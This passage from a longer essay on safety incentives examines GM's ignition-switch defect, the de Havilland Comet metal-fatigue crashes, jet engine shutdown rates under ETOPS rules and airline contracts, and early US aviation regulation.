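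GM knew about the fault for at least a decade before it recalled the first 800,000 or so cars in February 2014. Documents it gave Congress showed that in 2005 it considered and rejected a better switch that would have cost about 90 cents more per car. The following year an engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so people comparing older and newer cars could not tell from the number that the part had changed. NHTSA considered opening an investigation in 2007 and decided against it.

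A lawsuit finally exposed the change. Brooke Melton died in her Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer took apart switches from different years and found they did not match. GM later paid compensation for 124 deaths and forfeited $900 million to the US government to settle a criminal case. In 2014 it recalled nearly 30 million cars worldwide for this and other faults.

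The threat of liability had not been enough to make GM spend 90 cents. But the regulator had also missed the defect, and the Meltons' lawyer had a reason to keep looking. Lawsuits can therefore uncover risks that buyers and officials have missed, but only if someone has already been hurt and can afford to investigate.

### Harm that courts cannot reach

Product liability cases come after the harm, and they move slowly. The appeal in *Grimshaw* ended nine years after the crash, when Ford had already stopped making Pintos. That delay is tolerable when a defect kills a few people a year, because early cases can still protect later customers. Lawsuits offer much less protection against a product whose first serious failure is a disaster.

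Victims also have to show what caused their injuries. Pinto fires left unusually good evidence, since some of the dead had burns but no broken bones or other signs of a fatal impact. Even so, Parsons found that police records were not enough to separate injuries caused by fire from those caused by the collision. Crashes caused by the ignition switch could easily look like the driver's mistake. A company has less reason to fear lawsuits if it expects most victims to blame themselves or bad luck.

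Finally, plaintiffs can collect only what a firm owns, so the victims of a firm with too few assets to cover the damages would go mostly unpaid even if they won. Ford's net worth was $7.7 billion at the time of the trial, so it could pay for every Pinto fire many times over. GM went bankrupt in 2009, and the new company that took over its business argued that it was not responsible for many of the older ignition-switch claims. In 2016, a federal appeals court allowed some of those claims to proceed because GM had not told the owners about the defect before the bankruptcy.

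## The de Havilland Comet crashes

Ford put the Pinto on sale after its own tests had shown that the fuel tank leaked. The British firm de Havilland tested the cabin of the Comet, the first jet airliner, more severely than the rules required. Its results, unlike Ford's, convinced its engineers that the structure would be safe for at least ten years. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, each after less than two years in service.

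### The commercial stake

De Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946, when it needed civilian work to replace its wartime orders. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the firm hoped that its experience with jet fighters would give it a lead over other airliner makers. The state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), agreed to buy Comets two and a half years before the first prototype flew.

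The Comet began carrying passengers from London to Johannesburg on 2 May 1952. A route to Tokyo followed in April 1953 and halved the journey time (Withey, 2019, *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*). Cosgrove, the Boeing engineer, estimated that the Comet was five years ahead of its competitors. A structural failure could destroy that lead, so de Havilland stood to lose far more from a crash than the price of an aircraft.

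### Pressure and metal fatigue

Early jet engines worked efficiently only at high altitude, so the Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. To keep passengers comfortable, it held the cabin at the air pressure found at 8,000 feet. Cabin pressure could exceed the outside pressure by 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50% more than in most airliners. The cabin therefore swelled slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent, which together made one pressure cycle.

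Metal that can carry a heavy steady load may still break under a lighter load repeated many times, which is called metal fatigue. A tiny crack forms where the stress is high and grows a little with each cycle, until the remaining metal suddenly tears. The higher the stress, the fewer cycles the metal survives.

In a plain cylinder, the stress around the skin is

σ = pr/t

where p is the pressure difference, r the radius and t the thickness of the skin. The Comet's cabin had a radius of 61.5 inches and most of its skin was 0.028 inches thick, which gives about 18,000 psi. The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, so this looks comfortable. But the load has to pass around windows and hatches, which raises the stress at their corners. Thicker skin would have lowered the stress everywhere, but the Comet's engines were weak and each extra pound reduced the passengers or fuel it could carry.

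### De Havilland's tests

British and international rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, and to have a design strength of twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested two large cabin sections to twice the working pressure, partly because windows and doors had failed on other aircraft. The company also believed that a cabin that survived double pressure would not fail from fatigue at normal pressure, and the regulator, the Air Registration Board, agreed.

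Engineers began to doubt this belief around the middle of 1952. In June 1953 the Board proposed a new test for cabins, with 15,000 cycles at one and a quarter times the working pressure. The extra quarter allowed for differences between aircraft built to the same drawings. The following month de Havilland started a long fatigue test on the Comet's nose section, using only about the normal working pressure. The section had survived some 18,000 cycles, including 2,000 from earlier tests, when a crack at a window corner ended the test in September. De Havilland expected each Comet to make about 10,000 flights, and in July none had made more than about 800.

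The result was misleading because the same nose section had already been through the double-pressure tests, unlike any Comet in passenger service. At that pressure, the metal at the window corners stretched permanently, while the skin around it stretched only temporarily. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the corners. This squeeze offset some of the pull from later pressure cycles, so the highest stress at the corners was much lower than in a new aircraft and cracks took longer to develop. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, calls this process cold-working.

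The section was also incomplete, so de Havilland had to close its open end with a stiff bulkhead. The bulkhead was near the windows and may have changed the stress around them.

Robert Harper, the firm's chief structural engineer, told the court of inquiry that he had known overloading might lengthen the section's life. He thought the margin was large enough for this not to matter, and the court considered that reasonable at the time. Even without the overloading, testing one cabin would have left doubt, because the court's experts expected the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures to vary by at least nine to one when the stress was high. If the range had been nine to one here and the nose section had been the strongest example, the weakest would have failed after 2,000 flights.

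### Two crashes and a return to service

On 10 January 1954, G-ALYP, the Comet that had flown the first passenger service, left Rome for London. About 20 minutes later, as it climbed towards 27,000 feet, a radio message from its crew broke off in mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea near Elba, and all 35 people on board died.

BOAC suspended its Comet services at once. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then looked for possible causes, though the navy had not yet recovered much of the wreckage. The committee considered fatigue in the wings, but the 18,000 test cycles seemed to rule out fatigue in the main structure of the cabin. It thought fire was the most likely cause. De Havilland made many modifications, which the Board's chairman said were meant to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A separate advisory board acknowledged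 that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation but recommended that flights resume, and they did on 23 March.

Sixteen days later, on 8 April, a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples while climbing out of Rome, killing all 21 people on board. BOAC stopped flying Comets again, and this time the government withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness. (Another Comet had broken up near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed a violent storm, and the British inquiry saw no sufficient reason to disagree.)

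### The water tank

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April its director, Arnold Hall, ordered a fatigue test of a complete cabin. Engineers put a used Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so they would be able to examine and repair the cabin after a failure. With air, a failure would have been like a 500-pound bomb going off. Hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts, and the apparatus could simulate a two-hour flight in five minutes.

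G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurized flights before the test. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, the cabin burst from the corner of an escape-hatch window.

| Cabin | Highest test pressure, as a multiple of working pressure | Pressure cycles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's nose section | 2 | about 18,000 | Cracked at a window corner |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 1⅓ | 3,060 | Burst at an escape hatch |
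| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1⅓ | 1,290 | Broke up in flight |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 1⅓ | 900 | Broke up in flight |

The Farnborough team then measured how much the skin stretched near the window corners and estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the very edge, about two-thirds of the alloy's breaking strength. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but as an average over two or three inches of skin, so both figures could be right. A crack can start at a single highly stressed point.

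Meanwhile the navy was searching the seabed off Elba with underwater television cameras. By the end of August it had recovered about 70% of the aircraft. An Italian fishing boat brought up the most important piece, a panel from the cabin roof that showed signs of fatigue. Paint marks on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still intact.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. If G-ALYU's 3,060 cycles were typical, he thought it improbable that two other Comets would fail after about 1,000. The court answered that the three aircraft's lives differed by little more than three to one, well within the expected range, and Tye could not suggest another cause. The court concluded that fatigue of the pressure cabin had destroyed the Elba aircraft. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so the court said only that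 the cause of that crash was possibly the same. It found that no one had been negligent.

### The story of the square windows

The Comet's passenger windows were rectangles with rounded corners, although people often blame the crashes on square windows. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) gives the windows' size as 16.6 by 14 inches, with a corner radius of 3 inches. The court thought the break-up near Elba had probably started at a bolt hole near the corner of an opening in the roof for a radio aerial, not at a passenger window.

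The shape of the openings mattered because their corners raised the stress in the skin, but the holes for rivets and bolts raised it further. When Atkinson and colleagues tested another Comet cabin, cracks appeared at sixteen corners of windows and escape hatches, and every one began at a rivet hole rather than at the edge of the opening. Stress at the outer rivets was perhaps half that at the edge, but a sharp-edged hole could roughly triple it.

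Inspection would have been an unreliable safeguard, because by the time a crack in this test was a quarter of an inch long, about 90% of its life was over. The cabin showed no crack until 5,248 cycles, many more than G-ALYU had withstood before it failed, apparently because the engineers had applied cabin pressure but not the loads from the wings. Even a test of a complete cabin could therefore overstate how long an aircraft would last in service.

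Withey puts more weight on manufacturing flaws. Using crack measurements from the Farnborough tests and a method from 1963, he estimated how fast a crack of length a (in metres) would grow with the number of flights N:

da/dN = 1.5 × 10<sup>−41</sup> × σ<sup>5</sup> × (πa)<sup>5/2</sup>

Here σ is the stress in pascals. Withey assumed that G-ALYP began service with a 1.5 mm flaw at the bolt hole and broke up when the crack reached 165 mm. On those figures the cabin should have lasted 1,272 flights, and it lasted 1,290. The close match is partly luck. With a 1 mm flaw, the same equation gives about 2,340 flights, and with a 2 mm flaw, about 830. A stress 10% higher would shorten the life by more than a third. Withey also used the calculated stress for a plain cylinder, which is nearly twice what Farnborough measured in the general skin. But the calculation explains how a flaw too small to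 notice, under the head of a bolt, could determine how long an aircraft lasted.

### What the crashes cost in sales

The first Comets never returned to passenger service in their original form. Strengthening the cabin made them too heavy to be profitable, and de Havilland stopped developing the next two versions for airlines. The redesigned Comet 4 made the first scheduled jet flight across the Atlantic on 4 October 1958. Pan Am began flying the Boeing 707 three weeks later.

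| | First passenger service | Number built |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, all versions | May 1952 | 114 |
| Boeing 707, including the smaller 720 | October 1958 | 1,010 |
| Douglas DC-8 | September 1959 | 556 |

Cosgrove writes that the British aircraft industry never recovered from the accidents, and that the 707 and DC-8 took most of the market while de Havilland was correcting the fault. Because of the grounding, the firm lost four years in which it would have had little or no competition from other Western jets, along with the experience and income it would have gained from selling improved Comets.

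The crashes explain only part of the Comet's lost sales. The first Comets carried only 36 to 44 passengers, and estimates of their range run from 1,750 to 2,500 miles. The Comet 4 had about 80 seats, but the 707 could carry well over 100 people. American companies were also developing jets before anyone knew about the fault in the Comet's cabin. Douglas started work on one in 1952, and Boeing's prototype flew in July 1954, about three months after the Naples crash. The crashes probably account for most of the sales lost before 1958, but after that even a Comet with a perfect safety record would probably have lost much of the long-distance market to bigger aircraft because of its size and range.

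### New rules and safer structures

During the inquiry, the Air Registration Board announced that it would require tank tests of complete cabins. Manufacturers would have to supply at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. From July 1956, British rules required fatigue tests to use a cabin that had not already been through strength tests. De Havilland had mistakenly used the same cabin for both in 1953.

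Designers also moved from "safe-life" to "fail-safe" structures. The Comet was a safe-life design, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and replace or repair it before then. This works only if the estimate is right. Boeing designed the 707 to be fail-safe, with spare load paths and features that stop a crack from spreading, so the aircraft can survive the failure of one part. The extra structure may add weight, but the designer no longer has to predict exactly when a crack will start.

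Fail-safe structures work only if someone finds the broken part before its backup breaks too. In 1977 a Dan-Air 707 lost part of its tail to fatigue while landing. Modern rules, which the United States adopted in 1978, therefore require "damage tolerance", meaning the manufacturer must show that a damaged structure will stay safe until a scheduled inspection should find the damage. Regulators later had to address many small cracks occurring together, which can break a structure that would survive any one of them. Flight Safety Foundation attributes this "widespread fatigue damage" largely to years of repeated pressurization.

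De Havilland's rivals could read most of what the investigation had learned. The government published the court's report in 1955, and Percy Walker, who had led the structures department at Farnborough, described the test methods used there in an engineering journal article, *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* (Walker, 1956). The first production 707 did not fly until December 1957, so Boeing had time to use the findings, and Cosgrove says that both Boeing and Douglas did. They got almost free the knowledge that de Havilland had largely paid for in lost sales.

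### What de Havilland could have known

De Havilland's strong commercial motive to build a safe cabin led it to exceed the official strength requirements. But its engineers did not know that their test was misleading, and the prospect of ruin could not correct that. Savage raised the same problem about airlines, which may not know how safe they are. Before 1954 a stricter regulator might not have helped much either, because the Air Registration Board shared the firm's mistaken belief. Most of the Board's members represented aircraft makers, airlines and insurers, all of whom would lose money if airliners crashed.

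Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that this difficulty applies to any technology that must almost never fail. Proving that a part fails no more than once in a billion hours would take more than 114,000 years of testing. Engineers can combine shorter tests with calculations, but they can never be sure that a test matches real use in every way that matters. In Downer's account, modern airliners are reliable largely because manufacturers change designs slowly and learn from long experience in service. The Comet flew twice as high as its predecessors, with a much greater pressure difference between cabin and outside air, so past experience was a poor guide.

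However, engineers could have obtained some of the missing knowledge. The court noted that they already had ways to calculate stress in a pressure cabin and could have used them more widely. It also heard suggestions that the industry had underused the government's research centres, though it thought this criticism might be exaggerated.

The clearest missed opportunity came after the first crash, off Elba, when the authorities could have kept the Comet grounded until someone found the cause. That would have saved the 21 people who died on the Naples flight. Engineers started the tank test less than two months after Hall ordered it, using a method already common for boilers and pressure cabins. The court cleared everyone involved in the decision to resume flights, partly because no country normally grounded a whole aircraft type after one unexplained accident. A rule requiring such groundings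 would have cost BOAC and de Havilland money, but officials could have applied it without knowing anything about metal fatigue.

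## Airline purchasing and jet engine reliability

Any airline can count how often its engines stop, whereas no airline could have seen the fatigue problem in the Comet's cabin before buying the aircraft. The usual measure of engine reliability is the in-flight shutdown rate, which is how many times per 1,000 engine hours engines of one type stop in flight or pilots shut them down. A twin-engine aircraft accumulates ten engine hours on a five-hour flight.

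Airlines want a low shutdown rate for reasons that have little to do with crashes. Most shutdowns hurt nobody, because the aircraft can fly on without the engine, but the airline may have to divert the flight, rebook its passengers, cancel later flights and repair the engine. Airlines also employ engineers who can judge the engines, and they repeatedly order them in large numbers. They are much better placed than Ford's customers in 1956 to pay for reliability and check that they received it, so if customer demand can fund safety research in any market, it should be able to in this one.

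### Who pays when an engine fails

International Aero Engines' *V2500 General Terms of Sale*, a 1999 contract with the airline that became JetBlue, shows how much an expert buyer can demand. It covered engines for 25 new Airbus A320s, with options on 50 more. The maker gave guarantees on fuel consumption, maintenance costs, delays and cancellations, and shutdowns. If JetBlue's engines shut down more often than the guaranteed rate allowed, the maker owed it

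credit = (actual shutdowns − guaranteed shutdowns) × a fixed sum

The public copy of the contract blacks out the guaranteed shutdown rate and the credit amount. If the rate were 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours and the fleet flew 730,000 hours, the guarantee would allow seven shutdowns, and an airline that had ten would receive three credits. JetBlue could spend the credits only on parts, chosen jointly with the engine maker, that would correct the cause of the excess shutdowns. The guarantee covered only shutdowns caused by a failed engine part, and it assumed that JetBlue would use the engines fairly gently, with flights averaging at least 1.9 hours.

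A small airline learns little about an engine's reliability from its own flights. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the example of a fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. The fleet accumulates 730,000 engine hours a year, so seven shutdowns produce a rate just under 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. A fleet of ten aircraft accumulates only 73,000 hours, so a single shutdown produces a rate of 0.014. Buyers therefore need figures from every airline that uses the engine, and makers collect and publish them. One GE Aviation report shows that faults sent its CF6-80C2 engine to the workshop once every 10,101 hours, and the older CF6-6 once every 4,237 hours.

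Airlines traditionally paid for engine repairs by "time and materials", so a maker that also did repairs earned more when its engines broke down more often. In 1962 the British engine maker Bristol Siddeley, which Rolls-Royce later bought, began offering a fixed-rate service for the Viper engine on a small business jet. According to Rolls-Royce (2012), operators paid a set amount for each flying hour, and the maker replaced engines and accessories as needed. Rolls-Royce now sells airlines a similar service called *TotalCare*, in which it takes on the risk that an engine will need repair sooner, or cost more to repair, than expected.

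| Arrangement | Who pays for repairs | Who bears the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Time and materials | The airline | The airline |
| Guaranteed shutdown rate | Depends on the warranty, but the maker owes a credit for each excess shutdown | The airline, less any credit for delays and cancellations |
| Payment per flying hour | The maker | Mostly the airline, though the maker earns nothing while the engine is idle |

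Paying by the hour seems to make engines more reliable. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine, 2012) compared Rolls-Royce engines under the two kinds of repair contract. Airlines that choose to pay by the hour may differ from the rest, so the researchers first modelled that choice. They estimated that reliability was 25 to 40% higher under hourly payment. A 2009 draft had put the gain at 10 to 25%, so its size is uncertain. The improvement appeared to come from more frequent scheduled maintenance and more careful work at each visit, so the study is better evidence that contracts improve maintenance than that they improve design.

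Airlines can also buy their next engines from another manufacturer. The Los Angeles Times article *Are passenger jet engines hitting their technical limits?* reported in 2019 that Rolls-Royce expected to spend $3.1 billion on problems with its Trent 1000, whose turbine blades were wearing out early. About 40 Boeing 787s were out of service, and airlines wanted compensation. Air New Zealand switched an engine order to GE. The Indian airline IndiGo, whose Pratt & Whitney engines had shut down several times, placed a $20 billion order with a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran, although Pratt said the decision was about price.

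### Shutdown rates since the early jets

AirlineRatings' *How is a jet engine tested?* (2017) puts the shutdown rate of early jet engines at 0.9 per 1,000 hours, though it does not name an engine or a source. At that rate, a four-engine aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would have had about 11 shutdowns each year. The earliest figure from official records is for 1972, when Mangano and DeLucia's *Rotor Burst Protection Program* (1974) counted 2,854 shutdowns in about 19.6 million engine hours across the American airline fleet, or 0.15 per 1,000 hours.

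Most of the later figures come from companies that sell the aircraft or engines. Boeing's *Extended Range Operations* (2006) gives rates for its 767 and 777 on flights that took them far from airports. GE (2005) gives a rate for one version of its GE90, an engine built for the 777. GE Aerospace, as the company is now called, gives a rate for a later version. The rate for Pratt & Whitney's PW4000 comes from Aviation Week's *Pratt&Whitney's PW4000 engine operating on the Boeing 767*.

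| Engines | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|
| Early jets | about 0.9 |
| US airline fleet, 1972 | 0.15 |
| Boeing 767 on long-range flights, year to March 2006 | 0.004 |
| Boeing 777 on long-range flights, year to March 2006 | 0.003 |
| GE90-94B, 2005 | 0.003 |
| PW4000 on the Boeing 767 | 0.0026 |
| GE90-115B, shutdowns caused by the engine itself | 0.001 |

These rates are not fully comparable. Engines fail most often during take-off and climb, so a fleet flying long routes will have fewer shutdowns per hour than one flying short routes, even with identical engines. The GE90-115B figure also excludes shutdowns not caused by the engine. But these differences are very unlikely to explain a fall from 0.15 to 0.004 or less. GE Aerospace says that a pilot will probably fly a GE90-115B-powered 777 for a whole career without an engine-caused shutdown, which is consistent with a rate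 of 0.001. A pilot who flies a twin-engine aircraft 900 hours a year for thirty years accumulates 54,000 engine hours, which at that rate gives about a 5% chance of a shutdown.

### Permission to fly far from an airport

Part of this improvement came after regulators tied shutdown rates to the routes an aircraft could fly. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the American rule back to 1936, when an aircraft with two piston engines needed a usable landing field every 100 miles. From 1953, aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at the speed they could fly with one engine out. Three-engine aircraft became exempt in 1964. Airlines could still fly twin-engine jets across the Atlantic, but only on a longer route near Greenland and Iceland.

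Airlines pressed for a change to the one-hour limit because two engines cost less to buy, fuel and maintain than three or four. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes more generally in June 1985, and 180 minutes in December 1988. These rules became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Old Faithful*, in May 1985 a Trans World Airlines 767 became the first twin-engine airliner to fly directly from St Louis to Frankfurt without keeping to the one-hour limit.

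FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives the current thresholds. They apply to the 12-month average for all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine.

| Longest permitted diversion | Highest permitted shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 |

An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can win approval for 120 minutes only if the manufacturer lists changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. The fleet must normally build up 250,000 engine hours first. At a rate of 0.02, an engine type would have about five shutdowns in that time, which is enough for a rough measurement. Manufacturers can also qualify through extra testing before the aircraft enters service. Boeing did this with the 777, and the FAA approved it for 180 minutes from its first delivery, but European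 regulators limited it to 120 minutes for the first year.

The thresholds made reliability worth more to engine makers. An engine with a rate of 0.021 costs an airline hardly any more in repairs and delays than one with a rate of 0.019. But if only the second is approved for 180-minute diversions, it can serve ocean routes that the first can't, and airlines will pay for that. After the sale, the FAA monitors the engine's worldwide rate and can withdraw the approval if it rises too far, which would hurt every airline using the engine. Individual airlines can lose permission too. *Continuing the Etops Debate*, a critical paper from 1990, describes how regulators severely reduced a transatlantic airline's authority in 1989 after too many engine failures.

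Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 rates were 0.01 or lower. The agency attributes this to design changes and maintenance programmes that manufacturers introduced to keep their engines under the limit, and says aircraft with three and four engines also benefited. The FAA was judging its own rule and had no similar engines outside the rule for comparison. However, the advertising supports its account. GE advertised that the GE90-94B's rate was well below the ETOPS requirement, and Aviation Week described the PW4000's as eight times better than the standard.

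The rule cannot explain all of the improvement in reliability. It allowed 0.02 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for flights up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, and the best engines reached 0.003. Airlines save money with every shutdown they avoid, however good the engine already is, so they still wanted more reliability after the engine makers had met the threshold. Crash-test ratings, by contrast, give carmakers no reward for safety beyond the top grade.

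Airlines also used some of the gain in engine reliability to cut costs instead of improving safety. The 1990 paper asked why manufacturers had not first put the more reliable engines on three- and four-engine aircraft, which would then have had both better engines and more of them to rely on if one failed. Airlines moved to twin-engine aircraft instead. Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month worldwide in 1985, and Boeing's 757, 767 and 777 alone made about 33,000 in March 2006.

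### The chance of losing both engines

The case for letting twins cross oceans rests on how unlikely both engines are to fail on the same flight. Suppose that a flight lasts T hours, that a diversion takes D hours, and that each engine fails at random λ times per hour. Either engine could fail first, at any point in the flight, and the other would then have to fail during the diversion. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is approximately

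P = (2 × T × λ) × (D × λ)

For a 10-hour flight with a 3-hour diversion and a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, λ is 0.00002 per hour. The chance that one engine fails is 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or 0.04%. The chance that the other fails in the next three hours is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.006%. The chance of both happening is the product of the two, about 2.4 in 100 million.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 hours | One engine fails in 10 hours | The other fails in the next 3 hours | Both |
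|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 0.27% | about 5 in 100,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.006% | about 2.4 in 100 million |
| 0.003 | 0.006% | 0.0009% | about 5 in 10 billion |

The calculation multiplies by the failure rate twice, so cutting the rate by a factor of 45, from 0.9 to 0.02, makes a double failure about 2,000 times less likely. If airlines made 400,000 such flights a year, roughly Boeing's total for 2006, both engines would fail about 19 times a year at the older rate and about once a century at the newer one. These figures somewhat overstate the risk from independent failures, since an aircraft is three hours from an airport for only part of the flight, if at all.

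It is not safe to assume that a plane's engines will fail independently. According to AirlineRatings, Airbus said in the early 1990s that its twin-engine A330 would have to fly for 17,880 years before it lost both engines from independent causes. In August 2001, an Air Transat A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after its crew failed to realize that fuel was leaking, and it glided to an airport in the Azores. In 1983, an Air Canada 767 landed without power because ground staff had loaded too little fuel. The FAA cites both incidents and calls the safe landings extremely lucky.

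Bad weather can also stop both engines. A TACA airliner lost power in both CFM56 engines when it flew through rain and hail (Fehrm, 2024, *Bjorn's Corner*). The captain landed on a river bank, and the makers redesigned parts of the engine to keep rain and hail out of its core.

Even if shared causes were rare, they would account for most double engine failures. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine. At a rate of 0.02, the chance of a double failure from shared causes would be 0.04% divided by 1,000, or 40 in 100 million. That is about 17 times the risk from independent failures. More durable engine parts would not prevent shutdowns caused by running out of fuel, and JetBlue's guarantee would not have covered them, because no engine part would have failed.

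Regulators have addressed some of these causes. The 2007 rule requires new designs, with some exceptions, to warn the crew while there is still enough fuel for a safe diversion. Airlines need special procedures for maintenance on both engines, so that a mechanic does not repeat a mistake from one engine on the other. The FAA also published an industry review of engine hazards that highlighted human factors and power loss on several engines at once.

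### When an engine bursts

A shutdown rate does not distinguish between an engine that stops quietly and one that flies apart. In an uncontained failure, fragments break through the engine casing and may hit the cabin, fuel tanks or controls. Mangano and DeLucia found 30 uncontained failures in the United States in 1972, about one for every 95 shutdowns, including 19 during take-off. The American fleet had 16 in 1981 and 16 in 1982.

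The rules already required makers to show that an engine's casing could hold a broken blade before the regulator approved the design, a step called type certification. In a modern test, engineers release a fan blade while the engine is running at full speed. Yet in 1972, blade fragments escaped the casing in 24 of the 121 failures that threw them off, a share that Mangano and DeLucia considered surprisingly high. In the other six failures, a disc (the heavy wheel that holds the blades) or its rim broke, and fragments escaped every time. A casing strong enough to hold a burst disc would be too heavy to be practical, so makers and regulators try to stop discs from breaking by inspecting them and limiting their working lives.

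Those six failures amount to one per 3.3 million engine hours, approximately. Even at that rate, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft would expect one every four or five years, and an airline with ten would expect one every 45 years, which is too few for either to tell which maker's discs were safer. The 250,000 hours of experience that the FAA normally asks for before an ETOPS approval would probably include no disc failures. NASA paid for Mangano and DeLucia's study, which was part of a research programme on protecting aircraft from these fragments.

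On 19 July 1989 a fan disc broke apart in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the flight controls. They steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, but the aircraft crashed on landing and 112 of the 296 people on board died. The disc had cracked from a flaw that formed in its titanium during manufacture nearly two decades earlier, and inspectors had missed the crack.

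The engine was a GE CF6-6. In GE's fleet report from some years after the crash, the CF6-6 had a dispatch reliability of 99.99%, meaning that engine problems delayed or cancelled only about one flight in 10,000. No engine in the report had a higher figure. An airline could have used these figures to compare the engines' effects on its timetable, but not to learn about flaws inside the discs.

Certification tests missed a fault in the early CFM56. Its makers had used ground tests to show that its fan blades would not flutter, or vibrate dangerously in the airflow, but the blades did flutter in flight, and the vibration led to fatigue. In January 1989 a blade broke on a British Midland 737, the crew shut down the wrong engine, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. As with the Comet's cabin, the tests had not reproduced the conditions of real flights. The makers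 tested the engine in flight and redesigned the fan. They also needed four generations of high-pressure turbine blades to cure cracking and wear, although Fehrm notes that airlines now remember the CFM56 as bulletproof.

More recently, Pratt & Whitney found a defect in discs it had made from powdered metal. In July 2023 its parent company, RTX, disclosed that contamination in powder used between late 2015 and 2021 could cause discs to crack early. Two engine failures had already given warning of the problem. In March 2020 a disc burst during a take-off in Vietnam in a V2500, the type of engine JetBlue had bought. In December 2022 a rotor broke in one of Pratt's newer engines and the crew abandoned the take-off. Nobody died in either incident, and the FAA ordered inspections.

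In September 2023 RTX expected engine repairs to keep an average of about 350 aircraft on the ground from 2024 to 2026, and the repairs continued into 2026. RTX estimated that it and its partners would pay $6 billion to $7 billion, including compensation to airlines. Pratt therefore had a strong commercial reason to repair the engines, but airlines could not have demanded cleaner metal before anyone knew about the contamination.

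## Airline passengers, investors and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines can compare engines by their shutdown rates, but passengers have no such figure for the chance that an airline will crash, so they have to trust the industry. In the 1920s, aircraft makers found that they could not win that trust alone, so they asked the US government to regulate them.

### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

For two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, American pilots needed no federal licence and nobody inspected their aircraft. Many were barnstormers, who performed stunts at county fairs. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that barnstormers had 179 accidents in 1923, with 85 deaths. Their crashes hurt careful manufacturers too, because people who associated flying with death would not buy airline tickets. According to the Coolidge Foundation, the first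 airlines had no liability insurance.

Manufacturers therefore wanted federal safety standards, while barnstormers feared that regulation would put them out of business. The FAA writes that industry leaders urged the government to act because they believed aviation could not otherwise reach its full commercial potential. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The industry deserves only part of the credit for the Act. The Coolidge Foundation describes the industry's lobbyists as disunited. The historian Nick Komons, quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, thought the Act owed much to President Coolidge's political skill.

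By the end of the 1920s there were about 100 fatal accidents for every 100 million miles flown. The rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of that. The Act probably helped, but aircraft were also improving, and the rate fell another 90% by the 1950s and 90% again by the 1970s.

The manufacturers had a commercial reason to want safer flying, but they needed a regulator to make it profitable. No company could credibly certify itself or stop careless pilots from frightening its customers.

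### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

Airlines seldom mention their safety records in advertising, and Savage notes that the records of similar airlines in the same region are usually statistically indistinguishable. His model predicted that airlines would gain by offering different levels of safety, but it assumed that passengers could see the difference.

Passengers can learn little about an airline's safety from its crashes, because each airline has so few and the causes are often bizarre. They may not know whether to blame the airline, the weather or bad luck, and figures on pilots' mistakes are hard to obtain and interpret.

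Even an airline with a better safety record would find it awkward to advertise. People in the industry consider such claims unseemly, and reminding customers of crashes might put them off flying altogether. Airlines hint at safety instead, for example by praising their mechanics' experience. Some passengers prefer not to think about the risk at all. Airlines can more easily attract customers with better schedules or more legroom, which customers can compare before they book. Minimum standards also narrow the differences in safety by keeping the least safe airlines out of the market.

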